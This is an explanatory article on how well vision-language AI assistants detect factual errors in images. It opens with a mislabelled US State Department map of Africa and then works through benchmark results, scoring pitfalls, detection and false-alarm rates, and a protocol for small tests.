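# Do AI assistants notice factual errors in images? Tests, detection rates and the limits of AI checking

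## What it takes to notice an error in an image

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about a map, slide or photograph that a user uploads. Most of them run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. When an image contains a factual error, the model may miss it, or it may detect the error but not mention it. Researchers study both failures by showing models images with known errors, and the failure rates they find depend heavily on how they ask the question.

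A map shown at a US State Department briefing in 2026 illustrates the kind of error at issue. Jeff Graham, the acting US global AIDS coordinator, presented it on 26 July, the eve of the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro, at a briefing on new US health agreements with African governments. The map was meant to show where in Africa US money for AIDS programmes was on offer, country by country, according to The New Republic, in *State Department Map Labels Every African Country Wrong at Conference*. Lines ran from six country names beside the continent (Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon) to coloured shapes. No line led to the right country, as DeFrank noted in *State Department Map Incorrectly Labels African Countries at AIDS Conference* (2026).

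Emily Bass (2026), in *The US State Department Redraws the Map of Africa*, published the slide first and went through it name by name. Nigeria, which has an Atlantic coast, was landlocked. Mozambique was much too far north, and Côte d'Ivoire was on the wrong side of the continent. No line connected Cameroon's name to a shape, and one shape had no name. The colours beside the names did not match those of the shapes their lines led to. Bass thought Uganda and Malawi were at least in the right vicinity, though with the wrong borders, but a commenter under Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) put the "Malawi" shape nearer Botswana. The Map Room observed in *Mislabelled, Misplaced and Misshaped* (2026) that the continent's outline was fine. That may be why the slide could pass at a glance. The phrase "every country" appeared in headlines, but the map named only six, so the AI Incident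 Database's *Incident 1616* (2026) is more exact in referring to every labelled country.

Reuters analysed the image and found a watermark indicating that it came from OpenAI's tools (*US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, 2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. The State Department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had hastily changed the slide deck before the event. None of the reports says whether anyone asked an AI assistant to check the slide, so the incident is not evidence of how well assistants check images.

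In January 2026, a local office of the US National Weather Service posted an Idaho wind forecast map with invented towns, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed the use of generative AI to the Washington Post's Ruby Mellen, in *'Whata Bod'*. In August, a Kentucky middle school gave its students an agenda with a map that labelled their state "Venecky", and one student noticed within a day, according to Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026). The school designed the agenda itself, according to WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, but the district has not confirmed that anyone used AI.

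### True, AI-generated, or miscaptioned

Much of the coverage of these maps conflates three separate questions: whether the content is true, whether an AI tool made the picture, and whether the picture is what its caption claims. The photograph of the Rio slide that spread online in late July shows a false map, which an AI tool apparently made, judging by the watermark. But the photograph's caption, which called it a slide that the State Department had shown at an AIDS conference, is accurate, since Reuters watched a video of the presentation that included the map.

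Tools that check whether AI made an image don't show whether the image is accurate. OpenAI has a public page where anyone can upload a file to check whether OpenAI's products made it. The checker looks for C2PA metadata, a record of origin attached to the file, and for SynthID, a watermark hidden in the content. If ChatGPT had drawn both a correct map of Africa and a wrong one, and the signals had survived, the checker would give the same result for both. An empty result doesn't prove that a human drew the map, because the checker recognises only OpenAI's own signals.

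AI-made maps can be accurate, so recognizing that an AI made a map is not the same as finding an error in it. For *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026), Gizmodo asked four chatbots for a map of the United States after the Kentucky story broke. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate maps, while Gemini's included a "Nontana" next to Montana. Gizmodo informally tried each chatbot once, which is far too little to rank them.

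The caption question matters more for photographs, where a real picture of one event often circulates as a picture of another, but it can also arise with maps. The same Language Log commenter suggested that the coloured shapes on the Rio slide were river basins. The one labelled Uganda has a white blob where Lake Victoria would be, and the one labelled Nigeria roughly fits the land that drains into Lake Chad. The commenter was guessing with an atlas, and nobody has confirmed the idea. If the guess is right, the shapes were roughly correct for a map of drainage, and the error was introduced when someone, or some program, labelled them as countries.

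### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first part of a vision-language model, the image encoder, cuts this grid into squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A slide 1,024 pixels wide and 576 high gives 64 × 36 = 2,304 of the 16-pixel patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Over many layers, it then updates each vector using the others, so that the vector for a plain green patch also comes to include some information about the shape around it.

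A smaller network next converts the picture vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the vectors from the picture and the user's text as one long sequence, and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Some systems merge neighbouring patches to save computation, many shrink a large picture before cutting it up, and some assistants can crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer.

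This process never has to produce a table that lists "Nigeria" next to "green shape, Sahara". If the answer depends on which name belongs to which shape, the model has to work that out from the vectors. A printed name is fairly easy to recover because its letters fill most of a few patches. A connecting line is harder because it may be only two pixels wide and cross thirty patches, taking up a sliver of each. If the system shrinks the picture first, the line can fade into the background.

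The knowledge needed to notice the error comes from the model's training data, where many texts and maps show that Nigeria has a coast. That knowledge can conflict with the picture. Sometimes a learned expectation, meaning what a model assumes about a familiar thing from its training, overrides what the image shows, and the model describes the usual map of Africa instead of the altered one the user is looking at.

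### The four steps to a flag

Flagging an error means stating in the answer that something in the image is wrong. This requires seeing the detail, knowing the fact, comparing the two and reporting the mismatch. These four steps are a way to sort failures, but they aren't separate stages inside a model, whose layers handle them all together. The Rio slide has examples for each step, several of which involve people.

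To see which country the map labels as Mozambique, a viewer has to follow a thin line from the word "Mozambique" to where it ends. Bass got this wrong in the first version of her post and apologised, saying that the map was very hard to decipher. Another commenter on Language Log pointed out that a reader who goes by the colours and ignores the lines would find Côte d'Ivoire in the right place. What the map appears to show therefore depends on whether the viewer, human or model, follows the lines or the colours.

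For some errors, a checker also needs to know the correct fact. Mozambique is on the southeastern coast of Africa, but *US Government Burns Goodwill With Incorrect Map of Africa*, a Health Policy Watch article about the State Department's bad geography, put it on the west coast. A checker that believed this would still object to a map that placed Mozambique in the Horn of Africa, but it would also object to a correct map, so a wrong belief can cause a false alarm. Other errors need no outside knowledge. Anyone could see that Cameroon was on the list but had no line, even without knowing where Cameroon is.

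A person can see a wrong detail in an image and know the correct fact without connecting the two. Health Policy Watch, whose reporter attended the session, said Graham did not notice the mistakes when he displayed the map. As the official in charge of the US AIDS programme, he probably knew that Nigeria has a coast. He more likely missed the mistakes because he was halfway through a talk about grants and was looking at the grants, though this is a guess. Something similar can happen with a model. If the user asks it to add up the column of money beside the map, the task doesn't require it to check where Nigeria is.

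The last step is reporting the error. People can do this in many ways; in Rio they took screenshots and posted them online. A model in an ordinary chat can report an error only in its answer, and what it includes there depends on what the user wanted. If the user asks for a summary of the health agreements, the model might notice that the geography is wrong but leave that out as irrelevant, and the user couldn't tell from the answer whether the model had missed the error.

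Because a flag needs all four steps, the losses multiply:

P(flag) = P(see) × P(know, given see) × P(compare, given both) × P(report, given all three)

As a hypothetical example, if a model succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time, given that it succeeded at the ones before, it flags 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, or about 66% of errors. It misses about a third even though it is fairly reliable at every step. To flag 90% of errors, it would need a success rate of about 97.4% at every step. A single weak step can also greatly reduce the total. If reporting succeeds only 20% of the time and the other three steps stay at 90%, the model flags about 15% of errors.

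When a slide contains six errors, a model's chances of flagging each one are surely not independent. A model that cannot make out one thin line on the slide probably cannot make out the other lines either, and a model that treats geography as irrelevant to the request will pass over all the misplaced countries. If the chances were independent, a model with the 66% rate would flag at least one of the six errors more than 99% of the time and all six only about 8% of the time. The true chance of at least one flag is therefore lower, and nobody can say by how much without a test.

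### How the user asks

A missed error doesn't by itself show which step failed. Researchers can narrow it down by changing the question, because some questions leave the model with fewer steps. There are three common ways of asking, and the Rio slide could be used with any of them.

In an unprompted test, the user asks for something else, such as "Summarise this slide in two sentences for our ministry's newsletter", and the model must raise the error itself. Nothing in the request indicates that the map might be wrong, so the model has to manage all four steps and also judge that a warning is welcome. Most people use an assistant in roughly this way, and a staff member in a hurry might type a similar request.

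In an open check, the user asks whether anything is wrong without saying where to look, as in "Is there anything wrong with this slide?" The user has now asked the model to compare and report, but the model still has to search. The slide holds names, colours, lines, borders and sums of money, any of which could be the problem, and a model could complain about a missing column title and never get to the countries. The scoring has to settle whether such an answer counts as a success, and how to account for what the model would have said about a correct slide.

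A pointed question, such as "Does the line from the name Nigeria end at Nigeria?", directs the model to the detail that is wrong. The model doesn't have to search for the error or decide whether to mention it. It mostly has to see the line, know where Nigeria is and compare the two. If a model fails here, better instructions about reporting errors will not help. If it answers correctly here but says nothing in the unprompted test, it had what it needed to catch the error but either did not find it or did not report it.

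However, the wording of a pointed question can hint that the image contains an error. People rarely ask whether a line ends in the right place unless they suspect that it doesn't, and a model that has learned this pattern could answer "no" without examining the map. That answer would be right for the Rio slide but wrong for a correct one, so the results mean little until researchers ask the same question about correct images too. A pointed question would also have been the least useful kind to the State Department, because someone who thinks to ask whether Nigeria is in the right place has already done most of the checking.

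## How a test is built and scored

Two teams can test the same assistant on errors in slides and get very different scores. The score depends on where the errors came from, how the researchers worded the prompt, whether they also showed correct slides, and what they accepted as a right answer.

### Where the errors come from

A planted error is an error that researchers put into an otherwise correct image, so that they know the right answer. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, planted errors in webpages, slides and posters, such as a brand name that contradicts the rest of a shopping page. Planting lets researchers choose the kind and size of the error and keep the original for comparison, but the errors may not resemble the ones people make. Yan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model propose the edits, and human reviewers rejected 213 of the 747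 edited samples they checked. The team also tested o1, which may have had an advantage on errors it had proposed.

Other researchers collect errors from real documents. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions that peer reviewers had pointed out in scientific papers. People really made these mistakes, but the collection cannot include errors that every reviewer missed. Publicity can also make a real error a poor test item. Many articles now explain what is wrong with the Rio slide, so a model could get the answer from its training data or a web search without examining the map.

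Image generators are a third source of test images. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) took photographs from POPE, a standard set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and used Google's Gemini 3 to replace the object with an unrelated one. A generator can make many such images, but it may leave part of the old object or change something else, so a person should check every result.

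### How researchers establish the truth

Researchers who plant an error know what they changed, but they can't be sure that the rest of the image is correct. If the original image already had a wrong date and the model points it out, a careless scorer will count the correct remark as a false alarm.

Tests built from collected errors need human judgement from the start. For *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025), three volunteers searched the web for pictures with real spelling mistakes, such as "quite" for "quiet". One marked the wrong words in a picture, another checked them, and the third settled disagreements. In the study by Selch and colleagues, the first author annotated the contradictions and discussed doubtful cases with senior researchers. They accepted only contradictions that a reader could locate in a paper without deep specialist knowledge.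 This makes the answers more certain but leaves out errors that only a specialist would recognise.

### What the prompt gives away

The wording of a question can give the model part of the answer, whichever of the three ways of asking researchers choose. Selch and colleagues first wrote a multiple-choice question for each error, naming the figure and topic involved in the contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.4% when the researchers asked the same general question about every paper.

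Stating the number of errors in the prompt distorts the results more. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short English texts with three to seven language errors each. Some prompts asked whether the text had errors, and others gave a number. In a run with 83 texts, giving the true number raised the average score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04. For one text with four errors, GPT-4o found a single valid correction when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six errors, it repeated that correction and invented five more. Yang used no images, but a prompt such as "Find the six errors on this slide" could distort results in the same way.

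### Why correct images belong in the test

A clean control is a correct image that researchers include to check whether the model reports errors that are not there. Many tests have none. Every sample from Yan and colleagues contains an error, and so does every example in *MMErroR* (2026), a test of flawed reasoning about images. *MMErroR* acknowledges that this makes its detection task a stress test and not a full calibration benchmark. A model that always answered "there is an error" would get a perfect score for detecting that one exists.

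Liang and Zhang included correct images as well as misspelled ones. A test with only misspelled images would have ranked QwenVL-3B, a small open model, first of the eleven models, because it flagged 73.3% of them. But of all the images it flagged, only 48.7% contained a mistake. GPT-4o flagged just 48.1% of the misspelled images, but 98.7% of its flags were right.

Their correct images came from a different collection, so the two groups may differ in more than spelling. Using the same image with and without the error avoids this problem. Lan and colleagues tested six models on such pairs. When asked whether an object was present in the original photographs, the models correctly said "yes" in 93% to 99% of cases. After that object was swapped for another, they still wrongly said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. A model can apparently do well on the originals by recognising the kind of scene,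 since a photograph of a baseball field usually includes a glove. In another experiment, the team randomly deleted three-quarters of the vectors that represent the image, and the accuracy of two models on POPE fell by only about 3%.

### What counts as a hit

An answer like "Something looks off with this map" should not count as a hit. The model might have detected that the map wrongly shows Nigeria as landlocked, but it might also have reacted to the font, or it might report a problem whenever a user asks for one. The user also can't correct the slide with such an answer. Requiring the model to identify the error can lower its score considerably. In Liang and Zhang's test, QwenVL-3B's score fell from 73.3% to 16.6% when it had to identify the misspelled words, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.1% to 33.0%.

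*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammatical errors, recommends correcting the real error and testing again when a model may have flagged a sentence for the wrong reason. If the model still reports an error, its first flag is weak evidence that it found the real one. A test with matched images already includes this check.

The answer format also affects scores. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a model can sometimes work out the right one from the options alone. Selch and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for random guessing. Rewriting the options in a uniform, structured form reduced this to 34.0%. A list of options also narrows the search. In the test by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o found 33.1% of the errors when it answered freely and 47.8% when it could choose from descriptions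 of the items on the page. Adding an "unknown" option doesn't reliably stop guessing. When Lan and colleagues removed the picture altogether, six of seven models never chose "unknown".

Free answers are closer to ordinary use, but a grader has to decide whether an answer such as "the geography seems inconsistent" is specific enough. If the model must mark the error with a point, a box or the number of an item on the page, a program can compare the mark with the known location. But a model could mark the right word, such as "Nigeria", because of its font, or describe the error correctly and mark the wrong spot.

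Parts of the same answer can contradict each other. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked GPT-6.1 to list the position of every shape in 50 crowded scenes and to state how many of each kind there were. It listed every shape correctly in 20 scenes, but its stated counts were wrong in 19 of those 20. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which part they will score. For images, the safest option is to ask for both the error and its location.

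### When an AI model grades the answers

A large test produces thousands of free-text answers, so researchers often have an AI model grade them. To check how far such graders agree, Selch and colleagues had three of them rate the same answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the real error. GPT-5 gave a rating above 3 to 24% of the answers from one model, InternVL3.5 38B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 34% and GLM-4.5V for 46%. The graders tended to favour answers from their own model families, and GPT-5 could rate the same answer differently on another run.

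A grader's mistakes don't simply cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grader as a test with error rates of its own. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and also 20% of wrong ones. If the model under test is right only 10% of the time, its raw score will be

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27,

which is almost three times the true figure. If people grade a sample of the same answers, researchers can estimate the grader's two error rates and correct the score:

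true share = (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader may be more lenient with one model's answers than with another's. Researchers comparing two models therefore shouldn't apply the same correction to both unless they can justify it.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers summarise a test with clean controls:

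detection rate = wrong images in which the model identifies the actual error ÷ all wrong images

false-alarm rate = correct images in which the model reports an error ÷ all correct images

A test needs to report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A model that objected to every detail could detect 100% of errors, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%, while a model that never objected would have no false alarms and detect nothing. Overall accuracy can't replace the two rates, because if 5% of slides are wrong, the model that never objects is still right about 95% of them. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models judge claims about locations, rejects raw accuracy for this reason.

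How far a user can trust a flag depends on how common errors are, as well as on the checker's detection and false-alarm rates. If an office has 1,000 slides, of which 50 are wrong, a checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 40 wrong slides and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
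| Wrong slides | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct slides | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. Of the 865 slides without a flag, 10 contain errors, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all slides. The check may still be useful, because someone who reviews the 135 flagged slides will find 40 of the 50 errors.

In general, if p is the share of slides that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

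share of flags that are right = p × D ÷ (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

If half the slides were wrong, as in a test with matched pairs, 400 of the same checker's 450 flags would be correct, or 89%. So the share of correct flags in a published test doesn't apply to an office where most slides are fine. A reader has to use their own estimate of p.

### Telling right from wrong, and being quick to object

A checker can raise its detection rate by getting better at distinguishing wrong images from correct ones or by objecting more readily to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that the observer gets some amount of evidence for an error from each image and reports an error whenever that amount passes a threshold. Wrong images provide more evidence on average, but some correct images provide more than some wrong ones.

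The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the checker above, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the groups apart. According to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a d′ of 1 corresponds to an average of 69% correct over the two groups, a d′ of 2 to 84% and a d′ of 3 to 93%.

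Now suppose the office adds "This slide contains an error" to every prompt, and that this lowers the threshold without changing d′. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the detection rate rises to about 94.5%. The checker catches about 47 of the 50 wrong slides but also flags 285 correct ones, and the share of flags that are right falls from 30% to 14%. A test without clean controls would show only the improvement in detection from 80% to 94.5%.

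Experiments show that the threshold can move separately from the ability to tell cases apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied language models that had to decide whether a situation called for an action, such as using a software tool. On one benchmark, two models had almost the same average accuracy, 65% and 64%, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it in most cases. The team also adjusted the models' internal activity directly, which moved the threshold without significantly changing how well they told the cases apart. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies the same distinction to a vision-language model that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe.

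A sentence in the prompt probably has this effect on some models and not others. When Yang replaced the question "Does this text have errors?" with a statement that the text had errors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reported about 0.6 more errors per text. The other four models showed no significant change. GPT-5.4 had already been reporting about seven errors too many per text. All the texts contained errors, so the experiment didn't measure how the statement affected the false-alarm rate on correct texts.

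d′ has some technical limits. If a model detects every error or raises no false alarms, z is infinite, and researchers usually add half a case to the count and one to the total. The correction can matter a lot. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-made portrait, and its d′ was 5.50 before the correction and 3.41 after it. The simple formula also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in both groups, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes alternatives for when it isn't. For image errors, researchers should calculate d′ from whether the model flagged anything at all. If a hit requires the exact error but any complaint counts as a false alarm, the two rates no longer measure the same kind of response.

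### How little a small test can show

Suppose a journalist shows an assistant ten maps with errors and it catches seven. The detection rate in the test is 70%, but the assistant's true rate on maps of this kind could be quite different. This uncertainty is commonly expressed as a 95% Wilson interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 7 hits in 10 images, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. For 70 hits in 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. Zero false alarms on ten correct control images is no more conclusive, since that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%.

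*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on 15 correct database queries. One model wrongly called 47% of the queries defective and two others made no such errors, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

Repeating the test on the same ten maps shows how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't replace testing more maps, because a model often repeats its mistakes. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 a second time, it caught only 17% of the errors it had missed the first time.

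### A protocol for a small test

The following test is small enough for one person with some help, and it gives both rates for each way of asking.

1. Collect 30 correct images of the kind that matters, such as slides with maps. Have a second person look for errors that are already there.
2. Copy each image and change one fact in the copy with ordinary editing software, for example by swapping two country names. Save both versions at the same size and in the same format. Write down the planted error before testing.
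3. Write three prompts for each pair: an unprompted request, an open check and a pointed question about the changed detail. Use identical wording for the right and wrong versions.
4. Give the model each prompt three times, always in a new chat and with any memory feature off, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This makes 30 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 540 answers.
5. Have two people sort the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the unprompted requests and open checks, they record whether the answer names the planted error, reports a different error or reports none. They check any unexpected complaint against the facts before they call it a false alarm. For the pointed question, they record whether the answer is right for that version.
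6. Calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each prompt. Count an image as flagged if at least two of the three runs flag it, and base the interval on 30 images, not 90 runs. A result of 21 hits in 30 would give a range from 52% to 83%.
7. Record the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, and whether the assistant could search the web or enlarge the image. "ChatGPT" is not enough, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name.

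## Tests in which the model is told to look for an error

In 2025 tests that told models to look for errors, the best models still missed between a third and four-fifths of the errors in slides, webpages and scientific papers. Detection rates are even lower when nobody asks the model to check. The best models recognised about nine in ten misleading charts from the web, but they also flagged as misleading about a third of the charts that were fine.

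### Planted errors in webpages, slides and posters

Yan and colleagues released their test, MMIR, in February 2025. It has 534 images, each edited to contain one inconsistency from one of five categories. Of these, 240 show webpages, 223 show slides, charts or diagrams, and 71 show posters.

| Category | Images | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 138 | A tea has "Caffeinated" in its title and "Caffeine-free" in its description |
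| Identity misattribution | 84 | A product with China as its country of origin has a US manufacturer |
| Contextual mismatch | 141 | A photo of diplomats shaking hands illustrates an article about violent clashes |
| Quantitative discrepancy | 76 | A graph labelled "50% growth" has flat bars |
| Temporal or spatial incoherence | 95 | A map labelled "North America" has European landmarks on it |

MMIR required each planted error to create a conflict that could be seen on the page without outside knowledge. It therefore mostly tests whether a model can compare two parts of an image. A slide showing Nigeria as landlocked would have qualified only if something else on the slide contradicted it.

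In the open setting, the model answered in its own words. A smaller OpenAI model, o1-mini, then identified the item on the page that the answer referred to, and the team compared that item with the planted error. In the multiple-choice setting, the model also received written descriptions of the items on the page and chose from them. The scores are percentages of errors found.

| Model | Webpages | Slides, charts, diagrams | Posters | All, open | All, multiple choice |
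|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47.9 | 59.2 | 38.7 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 33.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.5 | 29.1 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 24.2 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 6.9 | 24.4 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 4.3 |

In the open setting, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, found about half of the errors, though o1 had proposed those errors itself. GPT-4o found a third. The other four models, which anyone can download, found fewer than one in five. They are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the gap may have more to do with size than with who owns the model.

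The written descriptions raised GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points and o1's by less than one. GPT-4o could apparently compare two items when they were described in words, but often failed to read or find them in the picture. Phi-3.5-Vision did much worse with the descriptions, perhaps because the average multiple-choice question was 383 words long.

Accuracy fell sharply as the number of items in an image rose. The slides, charts and diagrams had about 9 items each on average, the posters 28 and the webpages 39. The posters don't quite fit this pattern, since o1 scored lower on them than on the webpages. But there were only 71 posters, so o1's true accuracy on them could be from about 28% to 50%.

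The two OpenAI models had their largest lead on factual contradictions and identity errors, out of five categories. All six models struggled with numbers that didn't match. Conflicts between two images were the easiest to find, and errors confined to a single item were the hardest. Models may therefore have trouble with a slide like the one in Rio, where a wrong map can be consistent with everything around it.

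Yan and colleagues also tried three prompting methods to improve the scores. Telling the four small models to reason step by step changed their scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. Drawing boxes around the items in the image raised GPT-4o's score by 5.3 points, but didn't help o1 (−0.7) and helped the other models little or not at all. In the third method, the model named its five most likely candidates for the error, and the team marked them on the image and asked again. This added 4.4 points for GPT-4o, 4.6 for Qwen and 3.7 for LLaVA, but only 0.1 for o1. The boxes came from the files behind the pages, which a user with only a screenshot doesn't have.

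These results are for models from late 2024, and both OpenAI models have since had several successors. A similar test later in 2025 used harder material and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Errors that peer reviewers found

Selch and colleagues released PRISMM-Bench in October 2025. They began with 18,009 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. A language model picked out 6,056 remarks that might describe a contradiction, and a manual check of these left 384 contradictions in 353 papers. They used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviewers, because authors who reply usually correct the error and replace the file.

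One paper, for example, has a bar chart of how many attacks on an AI model succeeded. Some of its error bars, the lines that show uncertainty, extend below zero, although a count can't be negative. About 24% of the contradictions are within a single figure like this one, and about 22% are between a figure and the text.

The test has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options, so random guessing gets 25%. In the first, the model has to identify the contradiction, and in the second, it has to pick the right way to fix it. For these two tasks, the model was tested with the relevant excerpts, with the full page or pages, and with the whole paper. The third task uses only the 192 contradictions between two visual elements, such as a figure and a table. The model receives one element and has to pick the one that conflicts with it.

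| Model | Identify, excerpts | Identify, page | Identify, whole paper | Fix, excerpts | Match | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8 | 58.1 | 46.9 | 54.4 | 70.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 54.7 | 39.8 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 53.6 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 63.0 | 44.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.8 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
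| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 29.9 | 39.6 | 27.8 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest averages of the 21 models, and Gemma 3 4B had the lowest. The first three columns use the same errors and options, so the drop from left to right comes from the extra material. GPT-5 lost 17 points and Gemini lost 26. Part of the loss may come from small print, because the team packed each paper into five images with several pages side by side. Even so, someone who wants a report checked will probably get better results by giving the model one figure and the matching paragraph at a time.

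Reasoning helped here, although telling the small models in MMIR to think step by step had not. When Selch and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of InternVL3.5 38B, its score for identifying errors in excerpts fell from 54.4% to 40.4%. Without reasoning, the model reported that the labels in the bar chart overlapped, although they were legible. With reasoning, it ruled out the labels as the problem and then pointed out that a count can't fall below zero. Reasoning probably helped this model because its developers trained it to reason at length, whereas the small models in MMIR were only prompted to reason.

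Image resolution also affected scores. Halving the standard resolution lowered InternVL3.5 38B's score from 57.3% to 45.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69.5% to 67.2%. Doubling it raised Gemini's score by about one point but lowered InternVL's by five.

### How much of the score is guessing

The scores in the table are for structured answer options, which make guessing harder but don't prevent it. Without seeing any part of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro still identified 37.8% of the contradictions with these options, compared with 61.2% when the options were in ordinary English.

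Gemini's score with the whole paper, 39.8%, is only two points higher than its score with no paper at all. On this task, giving it 16 pages of evidence (the average length) was barely better than giving it nothing. It did use the shorter excerpts. To measure how much, the team calculated what share of the questions that a model would otherwise get wrong it gets right once it has the evidence:

(score with excerpts − score without) ÷ (100 − score without) = (65.9 − 37.8) ÷ (100 − 37.8) ≈ 45%

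Eight researchers each answered ten of the questions, with options in ordinary English. They got 27.5% right from the options alone, 77.5% with the excerpts and 65% with the whole paper. By the same formula, the excerpts closed 69% of the gap between their options-only score and 100%. Gemini scored higher on a comparable set of questions in English, with 81.6% from the excerpts and 83.8% from the whole paper, but it scored 70.1% there without any evidence. The human figures are based on 40 answers per setting, so the true rate with excerpts could be from about 62% to 88%.

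For part of the identification task, models answered in their own words, and AI models that could see the excerpts graded the answers. Depending on the grader, 42% to 62% of the answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the real error well. So the best models of autumn 2025 found roughly half of these errors when someone had already cut out the right part of the paper.

### Errors that got past the reviewers

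A reader who wants to know whether a paper can be trusted has to check all of it. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models whole papers and told them to list every error and its location. Their test, SPOT, contains 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 or later. The team found the errors in notices of withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and kept only those that the paper's own authors had admitted. Of these, 59 led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

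A report counted as right if it gave the correct location and GPT-4.1, acting as grader, judged that it described the known error. Every other report counted as wrong. Recall is the share of known errors that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
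| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about a fifth of the errors, and about 15 of every 16 reports it made were wrong. These figures imply roughly 300 reports in a run through all the papers, or three to four per paper.

The measured precision would be too low if many of the reports counted as wrong described real errors that nobody had noticed before. Son and colleagues had experts check the reports from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the papers. The experts found one such case, in which Gemini had spotted a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, an error of a factor of 10,000. Most of the other reports resembled mistakes a student might make. For example, o3 reported an inconsistency because a chemistry paper gave two concentrations for the same acid, but one was the concentration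 before mixing and the other after. Two papers are too few to estimate how often the models find unnoticed errors, but the check gives no reason to think that many of the reports counted as wrong were correct.

Repeating the check finds more errors. o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once in four attempts, compared with 18.4% in one attempt by the same measure. But a user would have to read four lists of reported errors, most of them false.

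SPOT has 27 cases of reused or manipulated images, such as the same microscope picture under two labels. The two models with the highest overall scores, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found none of these in four attempts, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4%. However, o3 found 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs, and GPT-4.1 found less than 5%.

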